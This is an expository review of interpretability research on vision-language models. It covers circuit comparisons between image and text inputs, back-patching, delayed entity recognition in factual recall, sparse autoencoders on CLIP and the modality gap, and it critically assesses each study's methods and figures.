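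Visual information may take more than one route to the answer, even for a single question. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2-VL-7B images of three squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square next to another. They then copied the last token's hidden state into this run from a second run, which had different colours and a different direction in the question. Copying the state at layers up to 19 did not change the answer. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour in the original image at the position the second question asked about. From layer 23, it gave the second run's colour. The last token therefore held the target's position before it held the colour.

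Salazar and colleagues count this as recognition and as support for direct reading, but the question also requires a spatial relation. The model might identify the relevant square at the question's tokens, then move its colour from the visual tokens to the last token. Patching the last token cannot confirm this, because it does not show where the colour came from. Salazar and colleagues also tested only single-token predictions, and they have not identified the attention heads that carry information along each route or studied how the routes develop during training.

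## Do images and text use the same circuits?

Vision-language models usually do better on a task when it is presented as text rather than as an image. For example, they count the bananas in a list of words more accurately than the bananas in a picture. One possible reason is that they process text and images with different components. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by finding a circuit for each version of a task and comparing the two.

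### Five tasks in two forms

They used five tasks:

- **Counting:** how many of one kind of object appear in a list of words or in a picture.
- **Arithmetic:** a calculation with two two-digit numbers, typed or shown as an image.
- **Spatial order:** the colour of, say, the third object from the left, in a drawn scene or in a sentence listing the colours.
- **Factual recall:** an athlete's sport, a musician's instrument or a landmark's country, given a name or a photograph.
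- **Sentiment:** whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, given a caption or a picture generated from it.

Each prompt has three parts: the data (the picture or the text that replaces it), the query, and the last token. The three models had these accuracies, in percent, with text first and images second:

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Spatial order | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
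| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

Text gave the higher accuracy in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The exceptions were counting and spatial order in Pixtral-12B.

### Finding a circuit and checking it

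A component here is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position. The researchers scored every component with attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of what a real patch would do, on three quarters of the prompts. They kept the highest-scoring few percent as a candidate circuit and tested it on the remaining prompts. In the test, they replaced the activation of every component outside the circuit with its activation on a prompt that has a different answer. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer survives:

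F = [LD(circuit) − LD(none)] / [LD(model) − LD(none)]

LD is the logit difference between the correct answer and the other prompt's answer. LD(model) is its value in the intact model, LD(circuit) is its value when only the circuit is intact, and LD(none) is its value when every component is replaced. If these are 4, 2.4 and −4, faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8.

For each task, Nikankin and colleagues chose the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%. The text circuits contained 1 to 20% of all components and the image circuits 3 to 20%. The image circuit was larger in every case but one, partly because an image takes up more positions. High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient for most of the effect on these prompts, but another set of components could be sufficient too.

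### Different components with interchangeable roles

The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components the circuits share by the number that appear in either one. They then rescaled the result so that 0 is the overlap expected between random circuits of the same sizes and 1 is a perfect match. For components at the data positions, they ignored the exact position, because a word does not correspond to any particular image patch.

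The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the last token, for an average of 18%. The low overlap at the query positions is the most surprising, since the question is nearly the same in both versions.

These percentages make the circuits look more separate than they are. Two circuits of 100 components that share 30 have an overlap of 30/170, or about 18%, although 30% of each circuit is shared. Unequal sizes also limit the overlap. Qwen2-VL-7B's factual recall circuits contain 2% of components for text and 8% for images, so the overlap could not exceed 25% even if the image circuit included the whole text circuit.

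*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports a large overlap between the neurons active in a VLM and those active in a related text-only model during mathematics tasks. This doesn't contradict the low overlap between image and text circuits, because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer, and because the paper compares two networks rather than two kinds of input to the same network.

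Nikankin and colleagues tested whether different components can still perform the same function by swapping parts of the text and image circuits. For instance, they gave the model a text prompt and kept the text circuit at the data positions and the last token, but used the image circuit's components at the query positions. They made swaps in both directions, measured faithfulness again, and compared the results with those from the original circuits and from swapping in random components.

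Swapping the query or last-token components had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data components lowered it to the level of random components. The researchers concluded that the model processes the question and produces the answer in functionally equivalent ways for images and text, and that the main difference is in how it processes the data.

The swap shows that either set of query components is enough to support the right answer. The two sets might still compute it differently, since the swap does not move any activations between image and text inputs. The result also suggests that the model has spare components. If it does, the scoring method may pick different ones for different sets of prompts. Comparing circuits from two samples of the same text task would show how much overlap to expect when the mechanism is the same.

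### Feeding late visual states into earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues then compared hidden states at the data positions. For each visual token, they found the most similar token in the matching text prompt at the same layer. Average similarity rose with depth but became high only after much of the information had moved to later positions. They suspected that visual tokens become text-like too late for the rest of the model to benefit.

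Back-patching tests this idea. Researchers had already used it on text questions that need two facts in sequence. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the picture and the question, and save the visual tokens' hidden states at a late layer.
2. Run it again, and overwrite the visual tokens at an earlier layer with the saved states.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, so that the question's tokens can read the late states sooner.

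For sentiment in Qwen2-VL-7B, the best version of back-patching copied states from a window of five layers around layer 15 to a window around layer 5. Across all models and tasks, back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. On 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

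Pixtral-12B's 17.8-point gain on sentiment made up about a quarter of the total gain over all 15 combinations of model and task, while no model gained more than 2.4 points on factual recall. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best for each model and task, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

Back-patching sends the visual tokens through some layers twice, so the extra computation alone might help. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, whose data is text-like from the start. This helped less than back-patching images in about 79% of cases. The main exception was factual recall in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, where the control did better more than half the time.

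This control is weak for some tasks because the models had little room to improve on text. All three already scored above 97% on sentiment, and two scored 99% on arithmetic. When the researchers repeated back-patching up to ten times, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task. This is clearer evidence against extra computation as the explanation, although repetition may have lowered accuracy by producing hidden states unlike any the layers received in training.

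Late alignment also does not explain the differences between models. Gemma-3-12B's visual tokens resembled the matching text through most of the network, but it had the largest average gap between text and images of the three models, at 15.6 points.

### Recognising an entity but not recalling the fact

Back-patching helped least on factual recall, which Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied in more detail in *Too Late to Recall*. When a text model reads "In which country is the Perito Moreno Glacier?", MLPs in its early layers add facts about the glacier at the token positions of its name. Later layers then carry the relevant fact to the last token. If the question shows a photograph of the glacier instead, the model first has to identify the glacier. The paper calls this a two-hop problem and argues that many VLMs don't finish identifying the subject until after the layers that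 look up facts.

They compared 14 VLMs answering from a picture with their language models answering from the entity's name. For VLMs trained on both kinds of input from the start, they used the same network for both. They first asked each VLM to name the entity and discarded the question if it failed, until they had 1,000 valid questions per model. Eleven of the 14 did worse with the picture. The table shows seven of them, including their scores when asked to reason before answering:

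| Model | Name (%) | Picture (%) | Name, with reasoning (%) | Picture, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The large losses were mostly in LLaVA-type models. Four of the eleven lost only two to four points, which could be partly due to chance.

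*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found a larger loss in seven VLMs. Average accuracy was 84.7% when the question named the entity and 42.1% when the model had to rely on the picture, although each model could identify the entities. But the test included only questions that the model had answered correctly when given both the name and the picture, which favours the score with names. The gap was widest for handwritten digits, so the difficulty isn't limited to recalling facts about famous things. The models were almost always right about sums such as "5 + 17", but only 31% of the time when the 5 was replaced by "the digit in the image".

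Gemma-3-12B lost nothing in the comparison by Venhoff and colleagues but 14 points in the one by Nikankin and colleagues, probably because only Venhoff and colleagues discarded entities the model could not name. The 14 points therefore probably include failures to recognize entities.

### Evidence that recognition comes too late

To find the cause, Venhoff and colleagues compared three LLaVA-type models, which lost a lot, with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or nothing. In all the text models, attribution patching found two important places, the early layers at the entity's name and the middle to late layers at the last token. With pictures, Gemma and Qwen again used both places, with the visual tokens taking the place of the name, while the LLaVA models used only the later one.

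The researchers also trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well at every layer.

These probes read the average hidden state of the question's tokens, not of the visual tokens, so they show when the object's identity reaches the question. The visual tokens may contain it well before then. The 50 kinds of object came from ImageNet, and CLIP can classify most ImageNet photographs on its own, so LLaVA's encoder has probably recognised many of these objects before its language model begins. Probing the visual tokens at each layer would show whether the objects are recognised late or whether their identity is only transferred to the question late.

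Venhoff and colleagues next tried to supply the missing step. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that the language model answered correctly from the name but the VLM answered wrongly from the picture. They saved the outputs of the language model's early MLPs at the name and inserted them into the VLM's early layers. The VLM's input contains no name, so they used gradients to choose the position where the insertion would most favour the language model's answer. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% for random positions and 13% for back-patching.

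The result supports the idea that the LLaVA models lack something early MLPs provide, but it is weaker evidence that they lack it because the visual states come too late. The inserted outputs came from a model that had been given the name, so they could supply the fact regardless of why it was missing. The choice of position also favoured the correct answer, and the researchers reported results for the best range of layers. Back-patching tests this timing more directly, and it did no better than inserting the outputs at random positions.

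If the problem is timing, writing out its reasoning should help a model, because once it has written the entity's name, its early layers can process the name as ordinary text. With reasoning, Pixtral-12B's deficit disappeared and LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell from 16 points to 8, though LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points with pictures and Gemma-3-27B gained 11, although neither had much of a deficit, so reasoning must also help in some other way.

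In newer models that reason before answering, the main difficulty seems to be recognizing what is pictured. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four such models on 1,257 questions about pictured entities. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the entity for another, and the models corrected 84.9% of those errors when the question named the entity. Venhoff and colleagues excluded such errors, so the two studies describe different failures.

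Min and colleagues also studied questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, inserting a sentence into a failed line of reasoning just before the first wrong guess. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the picture. Written reasoning can therefore help a model recognise an entity as well as recall facts about it, which may partly explain why models without a recall deficit benefited.

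### Does "too late" fit with tokens that are readable from the start?

Both explanations assume that changes to the visual tokens stop mattering at some depth. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, give good evidence for this in seven models. They chose questions that a model answered correctly from a clean photograph but wrongly from a blurred, noisy or dark version. They then replaced the hidden states of all visual tokens at one layer with those from the clean photograph. Beyond a certain layer, which differed between models, this corrected fewer than half as many answers as making the replacement at the input. In the five models they checked, probes and the logit lens still recovered information from the visual tokens beyond that layer.

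However, the questions were all multiple choice. Listing the possible answers can push a model towards the text-mediated route, so the visual tokens may matter for longer when the question is open-ended.

*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Replacing the results of computations on visual tokens with averages did little harm in the early or late layers but much more in the middle ones. Computation on visual tokens in the late layers evidently has little effect on the answer, and the same seems true of the early layers, where text models look up facts.

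It is harder to explain why visual tokens would be late to resemble text at all, since Krojer and colleagues could describe most of them in words at the input. One reason is that Nikankin and colleagues compared visual tokens with text at the same layer, while visual tokens at the input mostly resemble text from the middle layers.

This suggests that the visual tokens are in the wrong form for the early layers, rather than ready too late. The early MLPs learned to look up facts from words that had just entered the model. A visual token that resembles a word's representation at layer 10 may pass through these MLPs without triggering the lookup. That would explain why back-patching does so little for factual recall, since it gives the early layers states that are even less like new words. No one has tested this directly, and it doesn't explain the gains from back-patching on other tasks.

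Readable content may also be too general to identify an entity. In the LatentLens tests, "tower" would have counted as correct for the Eiffel Tower. When Wybitul and colleagues generated pictures from text representations, animals were often recognisable at layer 1, but famous people were almost never recognisable at any layer. This would fit a model that represents the kind of thing in early layers and its identity in later ones, though failing to generate recognisable pictures of people is weak evidence for this.

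Shanbhag and colleagues suggest instead that the visual tokens are usable from the start and that the model uses them only in late layers, but their evidence for this late use is weak. In PaliGemma-3B, the last token's average attention to a visual token was low until the final few of 18 layers. But the image has 1,024 visual tokens, so a low average can still add up to a large share of attention. Suppressing the 20 heads that attended most to the image also left accuracy on questions unchanged at 68%.

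The idea that each step has its own place in the network may be too simple. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studied two text models answering questions that require two to four facts in sequence. The intermediate entity became readable before the answer in two-fact questions, as expected, but the order often reversed when more facts were needed. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to a four-step question was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity was readable at the subject's name only from layer 5.6. Naming the country of a pictured glacier takes two steps, so the expected order may still hold there, but it may not hold for naming that country's capital, which takes three.

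## Can visual representations be split into separate concepts?

The visual token for one patch of a red bus may represent redness, metal and a vehicle at once. The logit lens and LatentLens find words that resemble the token's vector as a whole. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is instead designed to split the vector into its parts, without a list of words or concepts. It relies on the idea that a hidden state is a sum of feature directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

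### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on hidden states collected from a finished model. It converts a hidden state v into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds v from that list:

1. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector b from v and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one score per feature.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The simplest rule, ReLU, removes negative scores, while TopK keeps only the K highest. The remaining scores are the features' activations a₁, a₂ and so on.
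3. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results: v̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …
4. During training, a loss compares the reconstruction v̂ with the original:

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. TopK already limits the number of active features, so it does not need the second term.

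To rebuild many different hidden states from a few features each, the SAE has to find directions that recur, such as one for red that it can use for buses, apples and fire engines. The loss doesn't depend on what the features mean, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They usually run the model on a large set of images and look at the ones that activate a feature most. If these all show koalas, they label the feature "koala", but they still need to check that the label is right.

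### Features in CLIP's image encoder

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on the version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses. They wanted to measure how monosemantic each feature is, that is, how closely it keeps to a single concept. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly:

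score = Σ r(n, m) s(n, m) / Σ r(n, m), over all pairs of different images n and m

Here s(n, m) is the cosine similarity between the two images' DINOv2 vectors, and r(n, m) is the product of the feature's activations on the two images, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which could not produce the scores near 1 that the paper reports for features active on few images.

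To compare the score with human judgment, the researchers showed people two sets of 16 images, each containing the images that most activated one feature, and asked which set's images looked more alike. Across 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best feature of the widest SAEs scored 1.00. Both scores exaggerate the difference. An original neuron has a nonzero value for almost every image, so after rescaling, even unremarkable images count towards its score. A feature active on only two near-identical photographs would score close to 1.

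The distribution of scores is more informative. In an SAE with no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons, so the improvement comes at least partly from sparsity, not just from having more units. Scores rose overall until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer, then fell, although the number of high-scoring features kept growing.

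The SAE also captures less of the variation in CLIP's vectors when fewer features are active. It accounted for 31.3% of the variance with one active feature per image, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. Pach and colleagues preferred 20, which leaves a third of the variance unexplained by the features.

### Changing an answer by changing a feature

Pach and colleagues next inserted an SAE between the image encoder and the adapter of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They set one feature to a chosen value in every patch vector and let the rest of the model run as usual. In one test, they gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a "pencil" feature, the poem gradually turned into one about pencils. When they set a "knife" feature to negative values, the model stopped mentioning the knives in a photograph of a cutting board but still described the strawberries.

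They also ran a larger test, asking the model to name what an image showed in one word and setting a single feature to 100. They then measured how well the word matched the images that most activate that feature, using similarity in CLIP:

| Input | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

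For comparison, random pairs of photographs and class names averaged 0.185, and correct pairs averaged 0.283. Steering therefore raised the score about halfway from that of a random pair to that of a correct one.

The language model evidently responds to these directions. But as with the edits by Feucht and colleagues, such strong steering does not show how much the model normally relies on a feature. Suppressing the knife feature comes closer to showing this, although a negative value also adds the opposite direction rather than only removing the feature. The paper illustrates suppression with only two photographs.

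In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many features can be steered this precisely. They used a smaller CLIP model and an SAE with 49,152 features per layer. For each feature, they set the activation to 150 in all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score adds up the squared changes. It is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten.

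In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One feature led only to "dragon", while another spread its effect over "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features were steerable. The others may have no effect on CLIP's output, work only in combination, or represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

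A similar share of neurons was steerable, so the SAE's advantage comes from having more units. A quarter of the last layer's features (about 12,000) gave access to about 550 words, while a quarter of its neurons (192) gave access to about 50. On average, neurons therefore gave access to more words per unit than features did.

Joseph and colleagues also found that patch vectors in CLIP needed 300 to 700 active features each, compared with 20 to 50 for words in the language model GPT-2. This might mean a patch contains more separate things than a word does. However, the comparison is rough, because the number of active features also depends on λ and the GPT-2 autoencoders came from a different project.

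Switching features off can remove unwanted influences. Joseph and colleagues identified 495 features that were more active when an image had a misleading word written on it. Setting them to zero raised accuracy on three sets of such images from 66 to 72%, from 63 to 67% and from 54 to 79%, and lowered it on ordinary images by 0.7 points. The method helped much less with birds on mismatched backgrounds, where accuracy on the worst-affected group rose only from 22.4 to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted a loss of up to four points on other groups. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), steering features in CLIP's class token raised accuracy on three datasets, but by less in a larger CLIP model than in a smaller one.

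### The modality gap

These autoencoders processed only images. If a model has a single concept of a dog, an SAE trained on both images and text should find one feature that is active for photographs of dogs and for the word "dog". CLIP seems a good model to test, because its training places images near their captions in a shared space.

In CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, image vectors occupy one narrow cone and text vectors another. This separation is called the modality gap. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) found higher average cosine similarity between two images, or between two texts, than between an image and a text. The gap does little harm to search or classification, since the right caption only has to be closer to the image than other captions are.

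The gap between image and text vectors may depend on how a model combines its inputs. *Bridging Hidden States in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents two-dimensional maps in which CLIP's image and text vectors form distinct regions, while those of the paper's own model, whose encoders exchange information, largely overlap. Such maps distort distances, so they are only rough evidence.

### One concept, two features

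When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on image and text vectors together, most features turned out to serve only one of them. They tested CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, and gave each feature a modality score:

modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, and features at these extremes accounted for almost all of the total activation. A feature shared between pictures and words would score around 0.5. The SAE instead had one feature for a concept in pictures and another for the same concept in words, which is the modality split.

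Different training runs split the representations into similar features, at least among the most active ones. In five SAEs trained from different random starts, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of the activation, and the similarity between matched features in this group was 0.92. The average across all matched features was only 0.16. The unstable features were rare ones, such as "yaks".

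Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the split partly to the sparsity rule. Many features pointed almost at right angles to the directions that separate images from text, so in principle they could have been active for both. But the rule keeps only the highest scores, so if images score slightly higher than captions on a feature, it may be active for images but inactive for captions.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, put the cause in CLIP's own vectors. In their account, an image and its caption contain the same concepts with the same strengths z, but each concept has one direction φ for images and another, ψ, for text:

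image vector = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + …

text vector = z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + …

To estimate these directions, they trained one SAE on images and another on text. For each of 65 object categories from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions and object labels, they found the image feature and the text feature whose activity best indicated the object. The mean cosine distance between the two features' directions was 0.511, where 0 would mean the same direction and 1 a right angle.

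Two SAEs will differ somewhat even when trained on the same kind of data. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of image SAEs and pairs of text SAEs, and found smaller distances within these pairs than between image and text SAEs. The cut-off effect that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe can't easily explain this result, because images and text never competed for features within one SAE. The effect could still add to the split when images and text share an SAE.

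The geometry explains why an SAE would choose two features. A cosine distance of 0.511 means a cosine of ρ = 0.489, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. The best single direction for both lies midway, about 30 degrees from each. A vector of length 1 has a squared length of (1 + ρ)/2 = 0.74 along that midway direction, so the reconstruction loses

(1 − ρ)/2 = 0.511/2 ≈ 0.26

or about 26% of the squared length of both vectors. With two features, the loss is zero. As long as the SAE has features to spare, accurate reconstruction therefore favours splitting the concept. When it runs short, it merges directions that lie close together, whether or not they stand for the same concept.

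The argument depends on an image and its caption having the same content. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so some properties that nobody describes in words may have features specific to images.

### Three remedies and their costs

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, change the training so that an image and its caption activate the same features. They add a penalty on the image's activations z and the caption's activations w:

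penalty = Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

Suppose the image and the caption each activate one feature with strength 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if the features are different and √2, or about 1.41, if they are the same, so sharing a feature lowers the penalty. During training, the method also disables the same random selection of features for both, so both must be represented using the remaining features.

Kaushik and colleagues prove that if there is a dictionary in which every feature is active only for images or only for text, there is also one in which some features are active for both, provided the paired vectors are sufficiently aligned. But their construction allows one extra feature for every image-caption pair, so the dictionary may be too large to be useful. In practice, their method increased the number of features active for both images and text. When they classified ImageNet photographs by comparing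 feature activations, accuracy was 37.3% with their method and 30.3% with an ordinary SAE. Comparing CLIP's original vectors gave 68.6%, so the features still lacked much of the alignment between images and text.

Lee and colleagues show mathematically how this penalty affects a single concept with two directions. When the penalty's weight is small, the SAE keeps two features. Above a certain weight, it merges them into one feature midway between the two directions, with a reconstruction error of (1 − ρ)/2. At still larger weights, neither the image nor the caption activates any feature.

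Their own remedy leaves the directions alone. They train one SAE on images and one on text, measure which features tend to be active together on matching images and captions, and pair them off so that the total correlation is as high as possible. They compared this with other methods on a small CLIP model, keeping the total number of parameters the same:

| Method | Reconstruction error (COCO) | Correct caption ranked first | Correct image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
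|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with group-sparsity penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching gave by far the best retrieval without increasing the error, while the group-sparsity penalty did slightly better on ImageNet. The matched features also worked for steering. The researchers picked a text feature for an object, added the direction of the matching image feature to the representations of photographs without that object, and searched for similar photographs. This ranked photographs containing the object higher than the other methods did.

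However, matching keeps two separate sets of features and links each feature to at most one in the other set. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that an image feature for surfboards corresponded to a cluster of text features for different descriptions. Like the group-sparsity penalty, matching needs images with captions, and it will work less well if the captions describe the images poorly. Lee and colleagues tested only CLIP-style models and left models such as LLaVA to future work.

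In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers in text. They used visual and text tokens together, taken from four layers of the language model. Their method groups neighbouring image patches that attend to each other into regions, then penalises a feature for being active in many regions and a region for activating many features. A "hat" feature should then cover the hat without spreading to a black suit of similar colour.

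They used one model to describe the image patches that activated each feature. A second model summarised these descriptions, summarised the text that activated the feature, and judged whether the two summaries agreed. With ordinary SAEs, 66 to 77% of the features that had a clear meaning were active for both images and text, so the split between the two was much less complete in the model they studied than in CLIP. But the two summaries agreed for only 29 to 33% of these shared features, so a feature can be active for both while meaning something different in each. For example, even with the new training, one feature responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

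The new training raised the rate of agreement by 1 to 4 percentage points. It also made more features specific to images, so fewer remained that could agree:

| Layer | Shared features, before → after | Of these, summaries agree | Agreeing features as a share of all with a clear meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
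| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

The last column, the product of the other two, falls in three of the four layers. The method made features follow the outlines of objects more closely, which was its direct aim, but on these figures it does not increase the number of concepts that images and text share.

### Eyes in prose, code and typed pictures

An informal note from Anthropic, *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), seems to show much more sharing. The researchers examined SAE features from a middle layer of the company's language models. They used faces and animals drawn in ASCII art, which arranges typed characters into a picture, and in SVG, a code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes. They removed every comment that could have identified the parts of a drawing. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature was active for the eyes in both formats and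 for descriptions of eyes in several languages.

The feature depended on context. An @ sign activated it only after enough characters to suggest the outline of a face, and a circle in the SVG code activated it only after a larger circle that could be the head. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face in the code, the activation disappeared. Context could also mislead the model. When the researchers moved the lines for a dog's mouth away from its eyes, a "mouth" feature responded most to the dog's red collar.

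Some features also controlled what the model drew. Tarng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. Turning down a feature that is normally active just before the word "smile" produced a frown, and turning it down less produced a neutral face. Turning up a similar feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers.

However, all of these inputs are text. An SVG circle reaches the model as words and numbers, without an image encoder or adapter, so there is no modality gap. The note does show that a language model can connect a description of a shape with the thing it depicts. It presents selected examples but does not report how often features are shared, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

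CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to pictures of words rather than typed text, so they can't show whether real images and typed text share features. Other studies have compared the two directly. Papadimitriou and colleagues found almost complete separation between image and text features in CLIP-like models, while Liao and colleagues found that at most about a quarter of one VLM's interpretable features agreed across images and text. The VLM figure is uncertain because language models judged the agreement and may have counted small differences in wording as disagreement. But pictures and typed words can clearly share some features, since Venhoff and colleagues had already found that SAEs trained only on text could recover recognisable image content from visual tokens in later layers.

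### Regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that a concept is a direction. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, question this assumption for images. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, allowing eight active features per token, and it accounted for more than 88% of the variance. The features nevertheless did not look like a large set of nearly perpendicular directions:

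- Many features pointed in more similar directions than random vectors would, especially features useful for the same task.
- Some pairs pointed in almost opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts.
- Three features were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.
- Within one image, the patches' vectors changed smoothly from place to place, even after the researchers removed information about position.

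As an alternative, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It starts from archetypes, which are specific points in the space of hidden states, such as a typical rabbit or a typical brown. The archetypes form groups, for example one for animals and one for colours. Each group i defines a region Pᵢ containing every weighted average of its archetypes:

Pᵢ = all points w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1

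Such a region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A hidden state is then a sum of one point from each of a few regions. For a patch showing a rabbit, the sum might combine a point near "rabbit" in the animal region, one near "left" in the position region, and one near "foreground" in the depth region. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum. Within a region, the weights can only shift towards one archetype and away from others, whereas a feature's activation in an SAE can grow without limit.

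Attention provides a reason to expect this structure. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of the vectors it reads, and adding up the outputs of several heads gives a Minkowski sum. But the vectors a head reads differ for every image, so this does not imply a fixed set of archetypes. Hidden states also include contributions from MLPs. Language models use the same kind of attention, so the argument is not specific to images.

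Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, which they call preliminary. First, straight lines between two tokens quickly moved away from the data, while paths that stepped from one neighbouring token to the next stayed close. Second, a method that rebuilds tokens only from weighted averages of archetypes matched the SAE's accuracy with about ten archetypes per image. Third, archetypes tended to be active in clusters, as they should if they form groups.

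None of this evidence strongly supports the hypothesis. Paths that step between tokens stay close to the data by construction. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex, so straight lines between points in it should stay inside it. The fact that straight lines leave the data fits the hypothesis only if tokens draw on different regions or leave parts of them empty. The comparison with the SAE is also uneven, because the ten archetypes are chosen to describe a single image, while the SAE uses the same features for all images.

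If the hypothesis is right, researchers should measure how close a hidden state is to an archetype instead of how far it lies along a direction. Steering towards the "rabbit" archetype should also strengthen the concept only until the hidden state reaches that archetype. Pushing further would produce a state unlike any the model normally has. Strong steering does often stop helping or become harmful, but there are simpler explanations. For example, CLIP rescales its vectors, so once an added direction makes up most of a vector, adding more of it changes little. Joseph and colleagues found no further change above a steering strength of 150.

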